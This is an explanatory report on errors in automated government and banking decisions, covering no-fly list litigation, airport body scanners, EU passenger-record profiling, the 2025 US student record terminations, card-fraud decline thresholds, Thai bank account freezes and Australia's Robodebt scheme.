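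The trial judge, William Alsup, ordered the agencies to search all their databases and correct every trace of the form. Deleting an entry from the central database did not necessarily delete copies already exported to others, and he compared such information to "a bad credit report that will never go away". But he refused to require advance notice to everyone the government lists, because notice would help terrorists plan attacks. He instead allowed secrecy until the government acts against someone, and required a remedy after that. This compromise is fair in principle, but Ibrahim's case shows how slow a remedy can be when the affected person has to discover the error herself.

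The wrong boxes explain only part of what happened to her. Kelley had intended to put her on other lists, including the one that visa officers consult, and the reasons for her listing in 2009 remain secret. She still could not return to the United States when the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019. That ruling was about the fees of her lawyers, who had worked without pay on the understanding that the government would cover their fees if she won. The trial court had cut their claim by almost 90%, and the appeal judges ordered a new calculation. Few wrongly listed travellers could find a firm willing to wait that long for payment.

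The government did fix one error in the case quickly, after the judge told the lawyers to investigate. The error had kept Ibrahim's elder daughter, a US citizen, from boarding her flight to testify at the trial.

### Fikre and the removal that settled nothing

Ibrahim at least obtained an explanation for the original listing. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, alleges instead that the FBI listed him deliberately, for improper reasons. According to his allegations, summarised in the Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), he had travelled to Sudan on business when two agents at the US embassy told him he could not fly home. They questioned him about his mosque and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He refused. He says the authorities in the United Arab Emirates later held him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He then lived in Sweden until 2015 and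 sued from there.

In May 2016, about six years after listing Fikre, the government told him that he was off the list and asked the court to dismiss the case because nothing remained to decide. A district judge agreed, but an appeal court reversed the dismissal. The government then promised not to relist Fikre based on "currently available information". The district judge dismissed the case again, and the appeal court again reversed the dismissal.

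All nine justices sided with Fikre in March 2024. The government had promised not to relist him for what he had already done, but it had not shown that it wouldn't relist him for doing something similar in future. A court could hardly assess that risk without knowing why the government had put him on the list. At the hearing, according to a letter from the Department of Justice (2024), Justice Gorsuch asked why the government could not share enough information with the trial judge in a secure room.

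The ruling allowed Fikre's case to continue, fourteen years after he was put on the list. It prevents the government from ending such a lawsuit just by removing the plaintiff from the list. It did not establish that Fikre's allegations were true or that he was entitled to see classified evidence.

### Body scanners

Another automatic decision happens at the checkpoint itself. A passenger stands in a scanner that sends out millimetre waves, which are radio waves that pass through clothing and reflect off the body. Software checks the reflections for anything unusual and marks its location with a box on a generic outline of a person, for example over an ankle or the groin. Officers see this outline instead of an image of the passenger's body, and their procedures require them to search the marked area.

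The search is also the only human review of the alarm, so a person has to undergo an intrusive search to show that the machine was wrong. By contrast, engineers can investigate a needless automatic reactor shutdown without imposing anything further on the people nearby.

TSA classifies its scanners' false alarm rates. The best-known public figure is 54%, from a trial at Hamburg airport that ProPublica reported in 2011. More than half of the people scanned therefore had at least a partial pat-down that found nothing. Folds in clothing, buttons and sweat could set off the alarm. The software has since improved, so 54% is a poor estimate of today's rate, but governments have published little to replace it.

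The machines also flag some groups of passengers more often than others. GAO reported in 2014 that a national laboratory had found that the false alarm rate varied with passengers' body mass index and with headgear such as turbans and wigs. In 2019 ProPublica described frequent hair searches of Black women, whose thick or braided hair can trigger the machines. Transgender passengers could set off alarms because officers had to press a button for a male or a female body before each scan, and the software treated anatomy that didn't fit the choice as a possible weapon. TSA began installing software without the two buttons in 2023. In November 2022 GAO recommended that TSA assess whether its screening practices led to discrimination, which suggests that the agency had not yet measured the disparity adequately.

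### The EU's passenger records

European governments search airline bookings for suspects. A passenger name record, or PNR, is the file an airline keeps on a reservation, including contact details, itinerary and payment. Airlines collected this information for business before governments used it for policing, according to *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send the records to a police unit in each country, which processes them automatically to find people connected with terrorism or serious crime.

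The software checks travellers against databases of wanted people and objects, much like an American watchlist check. It also checks them against "pre-determined criteria", which Verfassungsblog (2023) describes as search profiles based on past investigations and intelligence. A profile might combine a route, a method of payment and a late booking. It can flag someone the police have never heard of, so there may be no mistaken identity to clear up and no database entry to correct.

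A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. For example, the "general remarks" field can now hold only the listed details about unaccompanied children. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), governments may process records from flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

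The judges had evidence that most of the software's matches were wrong. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), a campaign group's account, highlights that human reviewers rejected at least five of every six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019. The share of all passengers who were wrongly flagged was far smaller. A search for something rare will usually produce mostly false matches, as the invented bank's fraud score did. The people whose matches were accepted were not necessarily criminals either, because the reviewers had concluded only that those matches deserved further attention.

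The CJEU called the number of false positives "fairly substantial" but did not consider the system unsuitable, because the system had identified some passengers who did present a risk. The court said the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human verification that follows. The directive already required staff to review each match individually by non-automated means (Irion, 2022, *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*). The court added that countries must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and that the human result should prevail where it conflicts with the automated one.

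According to Verfassungsblog, it remains unsettled whether a false-match rate of six in seven or nine in ten would be too high. The court's reasoning makes a fixed limit difficult to set, since an accurate reviewer can in principle remove any number of false matches. But reviewers who reject most matches may become careless, and police still examine passengers' records in the meantime.

The court also barred self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can explain why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls this a de facto ban on machine learning. On a narrower reading, police could train a model once, inspect it and then leave it unchanged. This would satisfy the requirement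 for human review, but the court's other objection would still apply if nobody could explain the model's results.

### The Entry/Exit System and ETIAS

The EU has since replaced passport stamps for non-EU nationals on short stays with an automated Entry/Exit System (EES), which records their faces, fingerprints, entries and exits. The system began operating in stages on 12 October 2025, and the EU set 10 April 2026 as the date for full operation across the 29 participating countries. The rules allow border posts to suspend the biometric checks temporarily if queues become too long.

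The EU's Entry/Exit System counts each visitor's days against the usual limit of 90 days in any 180 and automatically lists people who appear to have overstayed. If an exit was not recorded, the list can include a traveller who left on time. The EU's border code allows the authorities to presume that this traveller overstayed, but the traveller can rebut the presumption with credible evidence, such as a ticket or proof of having been elsewhere. Someone who learns of the problem at the start of a later trip may no longer have the ticket.

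The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visa-exempt visitors before they travel. The EU scheduled its launch for the last quarter of 2026. For a transitional period of at least six months after launch, travellers without an authorisation can still enter if they meet the other entry conditions. Applicants will pay €20 and fill in an online form. Software will compare their answers with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a dedicated watchlist and risk indicators that can include age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation.

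If the software finds no match, it issues the authorisation without human involvement. If it finds one, staff at a central unit check whether the match is real, and a national official then decides. The regulation forbids that official to refuse an application automatically because of a risk indicator, so only approval can be automatic. Canada's visa triage works similarly. Automatic errors are therefore mostly approvals of people who should have been flagged, although an innocent applicant may still wait up to 30 days for a decision that most people receive within minutes.

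### The student records of 2025

Human involvement can add little when officials handle matches in bulk, as a US government check of foreign students showed in spring 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) keeps a database called SEVIS, in which universities and the government record the status of foreign students. Officials ran about 1.3 million names from it through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police use to look up warrants, missing people and criminal histories. They found about 6,400 matches, and ICE terminated more than 4,700 student records.

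The database includes people whom the police arrested but prosecutors never charged, and people whose charges a court dismissed, so a match did not mean that a student had committed a crime. Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, lost his SEVIS record over a 2018 reckless driving charge that prosecutors had dropped. Universities told many affected students to stop working or attending classes, and some students left the country. The government later argued in court that terminating a SEVIS record did not by itself end anyone's lawful status, but most of the students had no way of knowing this.

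Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, testified about the process before Judge Ana Reyes in Washington on 29 April. Between 10 and 20 employees had run the names over two to three weeks. Patel's name was on a spreadsheet with 734 students. The spreadsheet went to the State Department, where an official replied within about a day, "Please terminate all in SEVIS." Even working around the clock, one person would have had less than two minutes per student. Reyes concluded that nobody had examined the cases individually and remarked that someone could have avoided the whole problem by taking "a beat".

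For the students, the terminations had the same effect as automatic decisions. People ran the search and ordered the terminations, but the official who approved the list had neither the time nor, on this evidence, the information to judge each case.

The reversal came much faster than in Ibrahim's case. Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in at least 23 states granted temporary relief. On 25 April, within weeks of the terminations, government lawyers announced that ICE would restore the records while it wrote a new policy. The students had several advantages over people on a secret list: universities could see the terminated records, thousands of people discovered the same problem at once, and their lawyers could compare cases.

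The new policy emerged within days and gave ICE broader grounds, including the State Department's revocation of a student's visa. On 22 May, Jeffrey White, a federal judge in California, barred the government while the litigation continued from arresting the affected students or ending their legal status because of the earlier terminations.

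## Blocked cards and frozen accounts

A bank has less than a second to decide whether to authorise a card payment, whereas the officials who terminated thousands of student records in 2025 could have spent an hour on each one. Software therefore makes nearly all the payment decisions, and staff look at a small remainder afterwards. A wrong refusal usually embarrasses the customer for a minute. But if the bank freezes her account on a similar suspicion, she may be unable to pay her rent or buy stock for her shop.

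### From the tap to the refusal

When a customer taps her card, the terminal sends the card's details and the amount to the shop's bank, which passes them through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks that the card is valid and that the account has enough money. It also estimates the chance that someone else is using the card.

The estimate depends on features, the facts about a payment that a statistical model takes as input. They typically include the amount, the kind of shop, the country, the time of day and the number of payments in the past hour. Online shops can add others. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025), which describes several commercial tools, mentions checks on the buyer's internet address, billing address and card security code. A £900 purchase from an electronics shop abroad may be ordinary,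 but it looks suspicious if the same card paid for groceries at home twenty minutes earlier.

*ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, explains how a typical system gets from a payment's features to an action. A model produces a score between 0 and 1, usually the probability that the payment is fraudulent. A set of rules then accepts the payment, declines it or raises an alert. Each rule has a priority because one payment can trigger conflicting rules, such as one that accepts payments with low scores and another that declines large payments. Staff can switch a rule on or off at any time. The rules are not public, so a customer cannot find out which ones were in force when the bank refused her payment.

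Visa's CyberSource Decision Manager, a tool for merchants, screens a payment in under 600 milliseconds, according to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models*. The tool also lets staff replay past payments to test a different strategy. They have time to think about errors at that stage, but they are looking at totals rather than one customer's payment.

Analysts take over when the automatic process cannot settle a case. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail bank whose system alerts the customer to a suspicious payment. If the customer doesn't answer, or the payment isn't eligible for automatic handling, a fraud specialist investigates. Staff also handle disputes, in which customers report payments they didn't make. They therefore see many of the frauds that the software missed, but few of the genuine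 payments it refused outright. If a customer whose genuine payment was refused pays in cash and doesn't report the mistake, the bank may count the refusal as a prevented fraud.

### A million payments

Suppose a bank handles one million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine payments.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
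| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

The system approves 99% of genuine payments, yet only 800 of its 10,790 refusals, or 7.4%, stop a fraud. If only 100 of the million payments were fraudulent, it would stop 80 frauds and refuse 9,999 genuine payments, so more than 99% of its refusals would be mistakes.

Published estimates are somewhat better than the invented example. Roy Wedge and colleagues, in *Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction* (2018), cite industry estimates that one in five flagged payments is fraudulent and that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the previous year. If one in five is fraudulent, a system that catches 800 frauds would also wrongly refuse 3,200 payments, or 0.32% of the genuine payments in the example. The researchers also tested their own model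 on 1.85 million payments from a large bank. It produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system, so at least some of these errors were avoidable.

In 2015 the consultancy Javelin Strategy & Research estimated that American card issuers wrongly declined $118 billion of payments a year, compared with about $9 billion of actual card fraud. This is the best-known figure, but it overstates the harm because many of the customers will have bought the same thing with another card. Companies that sell fraud-detection software often repeat such figures, and banks rarely publish their own.

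### Whose costs count

The formula for the threshold follows from comparing the expected costs of approving and refusing a payment. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the bank's loss from a fraud, and *C* its cost when it refuses a genuine payment. If the bank approves the payment, its expected loss is *pL*. If it refuses, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Refusing is cheaper when

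*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a fraud costs the bank £200 and a wrongful refusal costs it £5 in lost fees and staff time, the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 5/205, or 2.4%, chance of being fraudulent. Suppose that including the harm to the customer, who may miss a train or have to leave her shopping behind, raises the cost of a wrongful refusal to £50. The threshold then rises to 50/250, or 20%.

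Refusing a payment with a 2.4% to 20% probability of fraud benefits the bank but does more harm than good when the harm to customers is included. If a bank refuses 100 payments that each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent, it avoids £2,000 of fraud and incurs £450 in costs, a gain of £1,550. Also counting the harm to customers, the 90 wrongful refusals cost £4,500, which is £2,500 more than the fraud avoided.

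The people in this range are likely to be those whose honest spending looks unusual, such as travellers, migrants sending money home and customers with new accounts. The bank has little history to compare with an unusual payment. A customer who has bought the same things in the same town for twenty years will seldom reach either threshold. This difference can arise without anyone at the bank intending it.

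Banks have some reason to care about the customer's inconvenience, since a customer who is refused too often may leave. In that case the bank's own *C* is more than £5. But this competitive pressure is weak, because customers cannot compare false decline rates before choosing a bank.

*L* also varies with the size of the payment and with the law. With *C* at £5, the threshold is about 0.25% for a £2,000 payment and 33% for a £10 payment. If customers have to bear the loss when a fraudster tricks them into sending money, their bank has little financial reason to stop the payment. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most such victims, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. This helps victims, but it also makes banks more willing to hold up genuine payments.

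### Thailand's frozen accounts

A frozen account can keep a customer from her wages and savings until someone releases it, much as a fraud flag can keep an Uber driver from working. In September 2025 many Thai shopkeepers found that a single transfer from a stranger could get their accounts frozen.

Thai police and banks were pursuing mule accounts, which fraudsters use to receive and move stolen money. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Society's *Emergency Decree on Measures for the Prevention and Suppression of Technological Crimes* (2023) requires a bank that suspects an account to suspend the transaction and notify whichever banks received the money next. Those banks must immediately suspend it too, for up to seven days. Suppose a victim sends 100,000 baht to a mule, who spends 20,000 of it on a refrigerator. The shop's account is now part of the money trail, even though the shopkeeper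 had no part in the fraud. The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025) reports that the head of Thailand's cybercrime police admitted fraudsters were increasingly laundering money this way.

Suspensions rose after banks and the government's anti-scam centre started tracing money through more accounts, as The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday to ease account freeze* (2025) explains. Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, the country's central bank, defended the wider search. She said victims take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). By then the criminals have moved the money several times.

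Police ordered some of the freezes, while the cybercrime chief said that banks automatically froze accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources. Because both police and banks could freeze accounts, errors were harder to undo. *Merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (Thai Newsroom, 2025) relays a case from a Facebook page in which a bank branch lifted a freeze over 860 baht (less than US$30), and a police division then ordered another for the same transfer. A merchant on the same page reportedly needed almost two months and 20 kilograms of documents to recover her account. These stories are unverified, but such problems are plausible when several bodies can each block the money.

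People could also have their accounts frozen without having received any suspect money. The Phuket News' *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (2025) describes a hospital doctor in Bangkok who complained that nine of his accounts, including those for his salary, had been frozen because a gang had opened an electronic wallet with his identity number.

Officials objected to the word "freeze". Wisit Wisitsora-at, the senior civil servant at the digital ministry, said that banks suspended only the suspicious amount and that freezing a whole account required a seizure warrant, Kaohoon International reported. But some customers said they could not use their accounts at all. Others saw negative balances, which the central bank attributed partly to police orders to hold more money than the account contained. One lawyer argued that a bank could not legally freeze an account unless a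 court or the anti-money-laundering office ordered it. His objection is stronger against whole-account freezes than against short suspensions, which the decree expressly requires.

### How many were innocent?

Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September. Officials then reviewed more than 100 cases and unblocked only 11, because most of the others were directly linked to the fraudulent money, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). This may suggest that around nine in ten suspensions were justified.

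The figure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the shopkeeper who sold the refrigerator also has a direct link to the fraudulent money. Daranee also explained the number differently in Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* (2025), saying that only 11 accounts were unfrozen immediately because of "verification limitations". Of more than 1,300 people who asked the anti-scam centre for help, only 300 supplied the necessary information. The rest might have been mules who preferred not to identify themselves, or traders who didn't know what to send. Either way, their money stayed blocked, at least until the suspension expired.

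The freezes also affected many people whose accounts the banks never froze. Traders put up signs refusing transfers, and customers queued at cash machines. A durian and seafood seller in Khon Kaen said that bank transfers made up 70–80% of her daily sales, so she could hardly switch to cash. In January 2026 the Bank of Thailand confirmed that fear of freezes had caused the unusual withdrawals, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). Counting only the people whom a system wrongly blocks would leave out this wider harm.

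### What Thailand changed

The authorities responded within days. As with the American students, thousands of people had discovered the same problem at once, and this time they included market traders across the country. The central bank told banks to release innocent customers' money within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. Reviewers would work through appeals in three rounds a day, giving priority to merchants and small sums. Banks would hold only the suspicious amount and text the customer instructions the same night. The central bank also promised a system that would release innocent accounts without waiting for a complaint.

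Senate committees proposed going further, with national criteria for identifying mule accounts and a shared database with an appeals procedure. The criteria would not be based solely on how many accounts a person has or how often money moves through them.

The crackdown continued, and by the end of March 2026 the running total of suspended accounts had reached 3.56 million, according to Thairath's *DE Ministry Cracks Down on Over 3.5 Million Horse Accounts* (2026) ("horse account" is the literal Thai term for a mule account). These accounts held around 8 billion baht, an average of only about 2,250 baht each. Claims that Thailand froze three million accounts in September 2025 alone are probably based on a running total like this one rather than the much smaller number for that month.

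By August 2026 the government was considering broader powers. Thairath's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds* (2026) describes draft criteria under which banks would block every account of an identified mule and freeze high-risk accounts before any victim had complained. A government spokeswoman acknowledged that this might affect innocent people, who could call the hotline. The plan targets named individuals, not everyone who received their money, so it doesn't formally contradict the promises of 2025. But freezing accounts before a complaint relies more heavily on prediction, and it is again up to the customer to start getting a mistake corrected.

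An account may leave a record even if it is not frozen. In Pattaya Mail's *When past cross-border transactions become “accumulated risk” in Thailand’s banking system*, a law firm says a bank refused a client a company account because he had received a personal transfer from a neighbouring country years earlier. The firm has an interest in presenting such problems as common, but its complaint that these flags have no clear expiry date resembles the American judge's worry about copies of a mistaken watchlist entry.

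### The banks' case

Banks have good reasons to act before they are certain of fraud. Stolen money can pass through several accounts in minutes, and once it has been withdrawn as cash or converted into cryptocurrency, the victim is unlikely to get it back. A bank can reverse a wrongful suspension, at least in principle. Many people would accept a four-hour delay for one trader if it protected a pensioner's savings.

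The amount of fraud the freezes prevent is harder to establish. Regulation Asia reported that a new Thai cybercrime law prevented $160 million in losses in about three months in 2025, while the authorities froze nearly 182,000 accounts. Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026) gives a government figure of 82 million baht, or $2.45 million, in prevented losses from October 2025 to June 2026. The two figures almost certainly measure different things. Private vendors' figures are also uncertain. CyberSource's figure of more than $33 billion in prevented fraud a year comes from its clients, and any such total may include genuine payments that the software refused.

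Liability gives banks another reason to be cautious. Chitranukroh, Wichawut and colleagues at the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins explain that, under Thailand's 2025 amendments, operators can be liable for losses from technology crime unless they prove that they complied with their regulator's standards. In the formula, liability raises *L* and lowers the threshold. A bank that follows the standards is protected, but the exemption gives it little reason to protect a trader from a wrongful freeze unless the standards require it.

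The law also sometimes forbids banks to explain their decisions. A bank can text a customer if it suspects that a thief is using her card, but if it suspects her of money laundering, it may have to stay silent so that she cannot destroy evidence or move the money. American banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report, and in the UK revealing one can be a crime. HSBC delayed several transfers for the businessman Jayesh Shah in 2006 and 2007 without telling him why. He sued for more than $300 million in losses, but the High Court ruled against him in 2012 because the bank had genuinely suspected money laundering.

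This limit on explanations is reasonable, but it covers less than banks sometimes imply. A bank can still tell a customer which transaction it has suspended, for how long, and whom to call. In *Banks to disclose reasons for blocking cards and suspending accounts* (2025), the Bank of Russia tells banks to give customers the reasons for a block and the steps for regaining access.

### Political responses in America, Britain and the EU

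American politicians have concentrated on "debanking", the closure of accounts because of a customer's views or line of business. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order on fair access to banking. It directed regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance, on the theory that examiners had used this vague idea to press banks into dropping lawful customers, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then adopted a joint rule to the same effect, in force from 9 June 2026, according to The Show-Me Banker's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed its own version in February 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

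According to the OCC (2026), the joint rule also bars the two agencies from encouraging a bank to close accounts because of customers' political or religious views. The rule restricts regulators and does not cover banks' fraud models. If a model freezes a shopkeeper's account because of an unusual deposit, the rule gives the shopkeeper no new right to an explanation or a review.

Britain's new rules also began with a political dispute, according to *Sit up and give notice*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird. In 2023 the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account after staff had discussed his views, so people made the decision rather than an automated system. The Financial Conduct Authority reviewed account closures that September and found no evidence that banks had closed accounts primarily over customers' political opinions, although it had doubts about the data.

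Under these rules, a bank must normally give 90 days' notice before it ends an open-ended contract for payment services, up from two months. It must also give specific reasons and tell customers that they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, according to Vixio, a regulatory news service. The rules apply only to contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, so at first they did not protect most existing customers. FIN's *Changes to payment services agreement termination rules agreed* notes that the notice period has exceptions. The rules also cover only the ending of a contract, so they do not apply when a bank refuses a payment or suspends an account for a week but keeps the contract in place.

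The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation will probably lead to more blocked payments. Banks will have to refuse a payment if the recipient's name and account identifier don't match, and a receiving bank will have to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. If a fraudster poses as a customer's bank and tricks her into approving a payment, the bank must refund her in full once she reports the fraud to the police and the bank. These duties protect fraud victims, but they also increase the amount a bank loses when it misses a fraud. Customers whom the software wrongly blocks will depend more on general data protection law, which the EU's highest court extended to some credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling.

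Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in November 2025, and the Parliament's economic committee approved the text in May 2026, as MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026) reports. Finologee, a software vendor, expected official publication in the second half of 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would be in 2028 if it is published when Finologee expected. The rules on checking recipients' names will apply six months later.

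## Welfare debts raised by computer in Australia and Michigan

Welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan used software to demand money from people who had claimed benefits, many of whom owed nothing. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and raised debts by comparing benefit records with tax records. Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, and for almost two years the software issued fraud findings that no employee had checked. Both agencies assumed that people earn their wages evenly over time and expected claimants to prove otherwise.

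### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the benefits office, Centrelink. The tax office also had wage figures, but DHS used them as annual totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes how DHS used these records to raise debts.

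1. The software took a person's wages for the year from tax office data.
2. It spread them evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. For each fortnight on benefit, it compared this average with the earnings she had reported.
4. If the average was higher, DHS invited her to show that she had not under-reported.
5. If she could not show this, or did not reply, DHS demanded back the benefit she would have lost on the higher figure.

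Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her wages total A$26,000, so the software attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, including those when she had no work. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (1,000 − 150), or A$425, per fortnight. Over 13 fortnights the calculated debt reaches A$5,525, although she owes nothing. A 10% penalty fee could raise it to A$6,077.50.

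For anyone who reported no earnings while on benefit, the calculated debt is

*D* = *n* × *t* × (*Y*/26 − *f*),

where *n* is the number of fortnights on benefit, *Y* the year's wages, *f* the amount a person may earn before benefit falls, and *t* the rate at which it then falls. The formula contains nothing about when the person worked. A man who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, and hid it while claiming benefit for 13 of them, would also receive a demand for A$5,525, but he would owe the money. Averaging cannot distinguish him from the woman who lost her job. It works for people with steady earnings, whereas many people claim unemployment benefit because their earnings have stopped.

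Averaging had a legitimate use. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the inquiry found that staff had rarely used averaging before Robodebt, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the average matched her real income. Robodebt dropped the other evidence and treated a recipient's silence as a reason to rely on the average.

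Human involvement varied over the years. Staff handled the first cases by hand in 2015. DHS moved the process online in July 2016, and by Christmas it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. After an outcry, DHS added a manual step in February 2017 before the software could calculate a debt by averaging. It also had to hire many temporary staff because the online system worked so badly that people phoned instead. The manual step wasn't human review in the full sense, because an employee who saw only the yearly total had no better information than the software, and the averaging rule stayed in place.

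### How many people, and how many mistakes

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, counted more than 500,000 victims. The totals depend on who is included, since a person could spend weeks looking for old payslips and end up with no debt.

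The best-known error rate is one in five, which Chesterman used. It comes from a DHS statement that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt once the review was complete. Critics concluded that the other 20% were errors. That figure understates the error rate because it counts every debt as correct, including the false A$5,525 in the example above.

In 2014, before the scheme began, DHS's own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated manually. Some of the differences may have been small, and some of these people may still have owed money, but a method that almost always gets the amount wrong is a poor basis for demanding repayment.

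Many people never replied to the letters. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% didn't respond to DHS's attempts to contact them, a far higher share than the department had assumed. At that response rate, the default outcome applies in most cases.

To collect the debts, the government used private debt collectors and withheld money from benefits and tax refunds, and it could ban debtors from leaving the country. Legislation in 2016 removed the six-year limit on recovering social security debts. Recipients told the Royal Commission about anxiety, shame and thoughts of suicide. Two mothers gave evidence on behalf of sons who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and the commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

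The scheme also lost money. The commission estimated that it cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million. The government had promised billions in savings in successive budgets.

### The advice that disappeared

A second department, Social Services (DSS), was responsible for social security law, and DHS needed its cooperation. When DHS officials described the plan in October 2014, DSS consulted its own lawyers, who advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In January 2015 a DSS official again advised strongly against the plan.

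DHS officials changed how they described the plan rather than drop it or ask Parliament to change the law. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for checking payments, reworded a draft brief for the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, to remove any mention of averaging or the need for legislation. DSS objected. The version Morrison signed on 20 February 2015 stated that the plan needed legislative change, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason.

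The warning was missing again when the proposal reached the Cabinet's budget committee in March. The document did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio.

The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately misled the Cabinet, and that the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, knew the document was misleading and stayed silent. It found that Morrison had allowed the Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask the obvious question of why a plan that had needed new legislation in February no longer needed it in March. Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, had seen no such contradiction, and the commission accepted that she could rely on her department's assurance. This standard is reasonable because ministers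 can notice when a serious objection disappears without explanation, even though they can't check every legal claim.

A second chance to stop the scheme came in January 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation. DSS officials met his staff but did not mention the 2014 advice. The department then obtained a new internal opinion, which defended averaging as a "last resort". When it eventually handed over both opinions, it falsely claimed that DHS had adjusted the plan to meet the earlier concerns.

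The Ombudsman published his report in April 2017, with a letter from the head of DSS stating that the scheme complied with the law. The Ombudsman had given this assurance substantial weight. For the next two years both departments cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, although its evidence on that point came largely from DSS.

Other warnings also came to nothing:

- Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at DHS, complained to her managers in 2016 that the process couldn't gather the information needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell, who did not engage with her concerns.
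- The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers had almost finished a critical report in 2017 when Campbell decided that it should not deliver it.
- The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to benefit decisions, overturned several debts. On 8 March 2017 it held that averaging gave an insufficient basis for one. DHS neither appealed nor changed the scheme.
- The law firm Clayton Utz advised DSS on the lawfulness of averaging in August 2018. DSS paid the invoice but left the advice in draft, and nobody gave it to the minister.

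Ministers publicly defended the scheme throughout. Alan Tudge, who took over Human Services in 2016, improved parts of the process, but he also used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The commission called this an abuse of power. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two suicides that families had linked to the scheme, but he did not order a comprehensive review. Michael Keenan approved travel bans in 2018, commenting, "We can go harder with this measure." His department had wrongly assured him that the legal basis was sound.

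According to the commission, Stuart Robert, the last minister in charge, publicly cited accuracy figures he knew could not be right. He explained that Cabinet ministers have a duty to defend government policy. The commission answered that this duty doesn't require them to make false statements of fact.

### How the scheme ended

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Five days after Madeleine Masterton filed her case, DHS recalculated her debt. The commission found that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. The government took similar steps in the case of the second recipient, Deanna Amato. The American government had used much the same tactic against Yonas Fikre.

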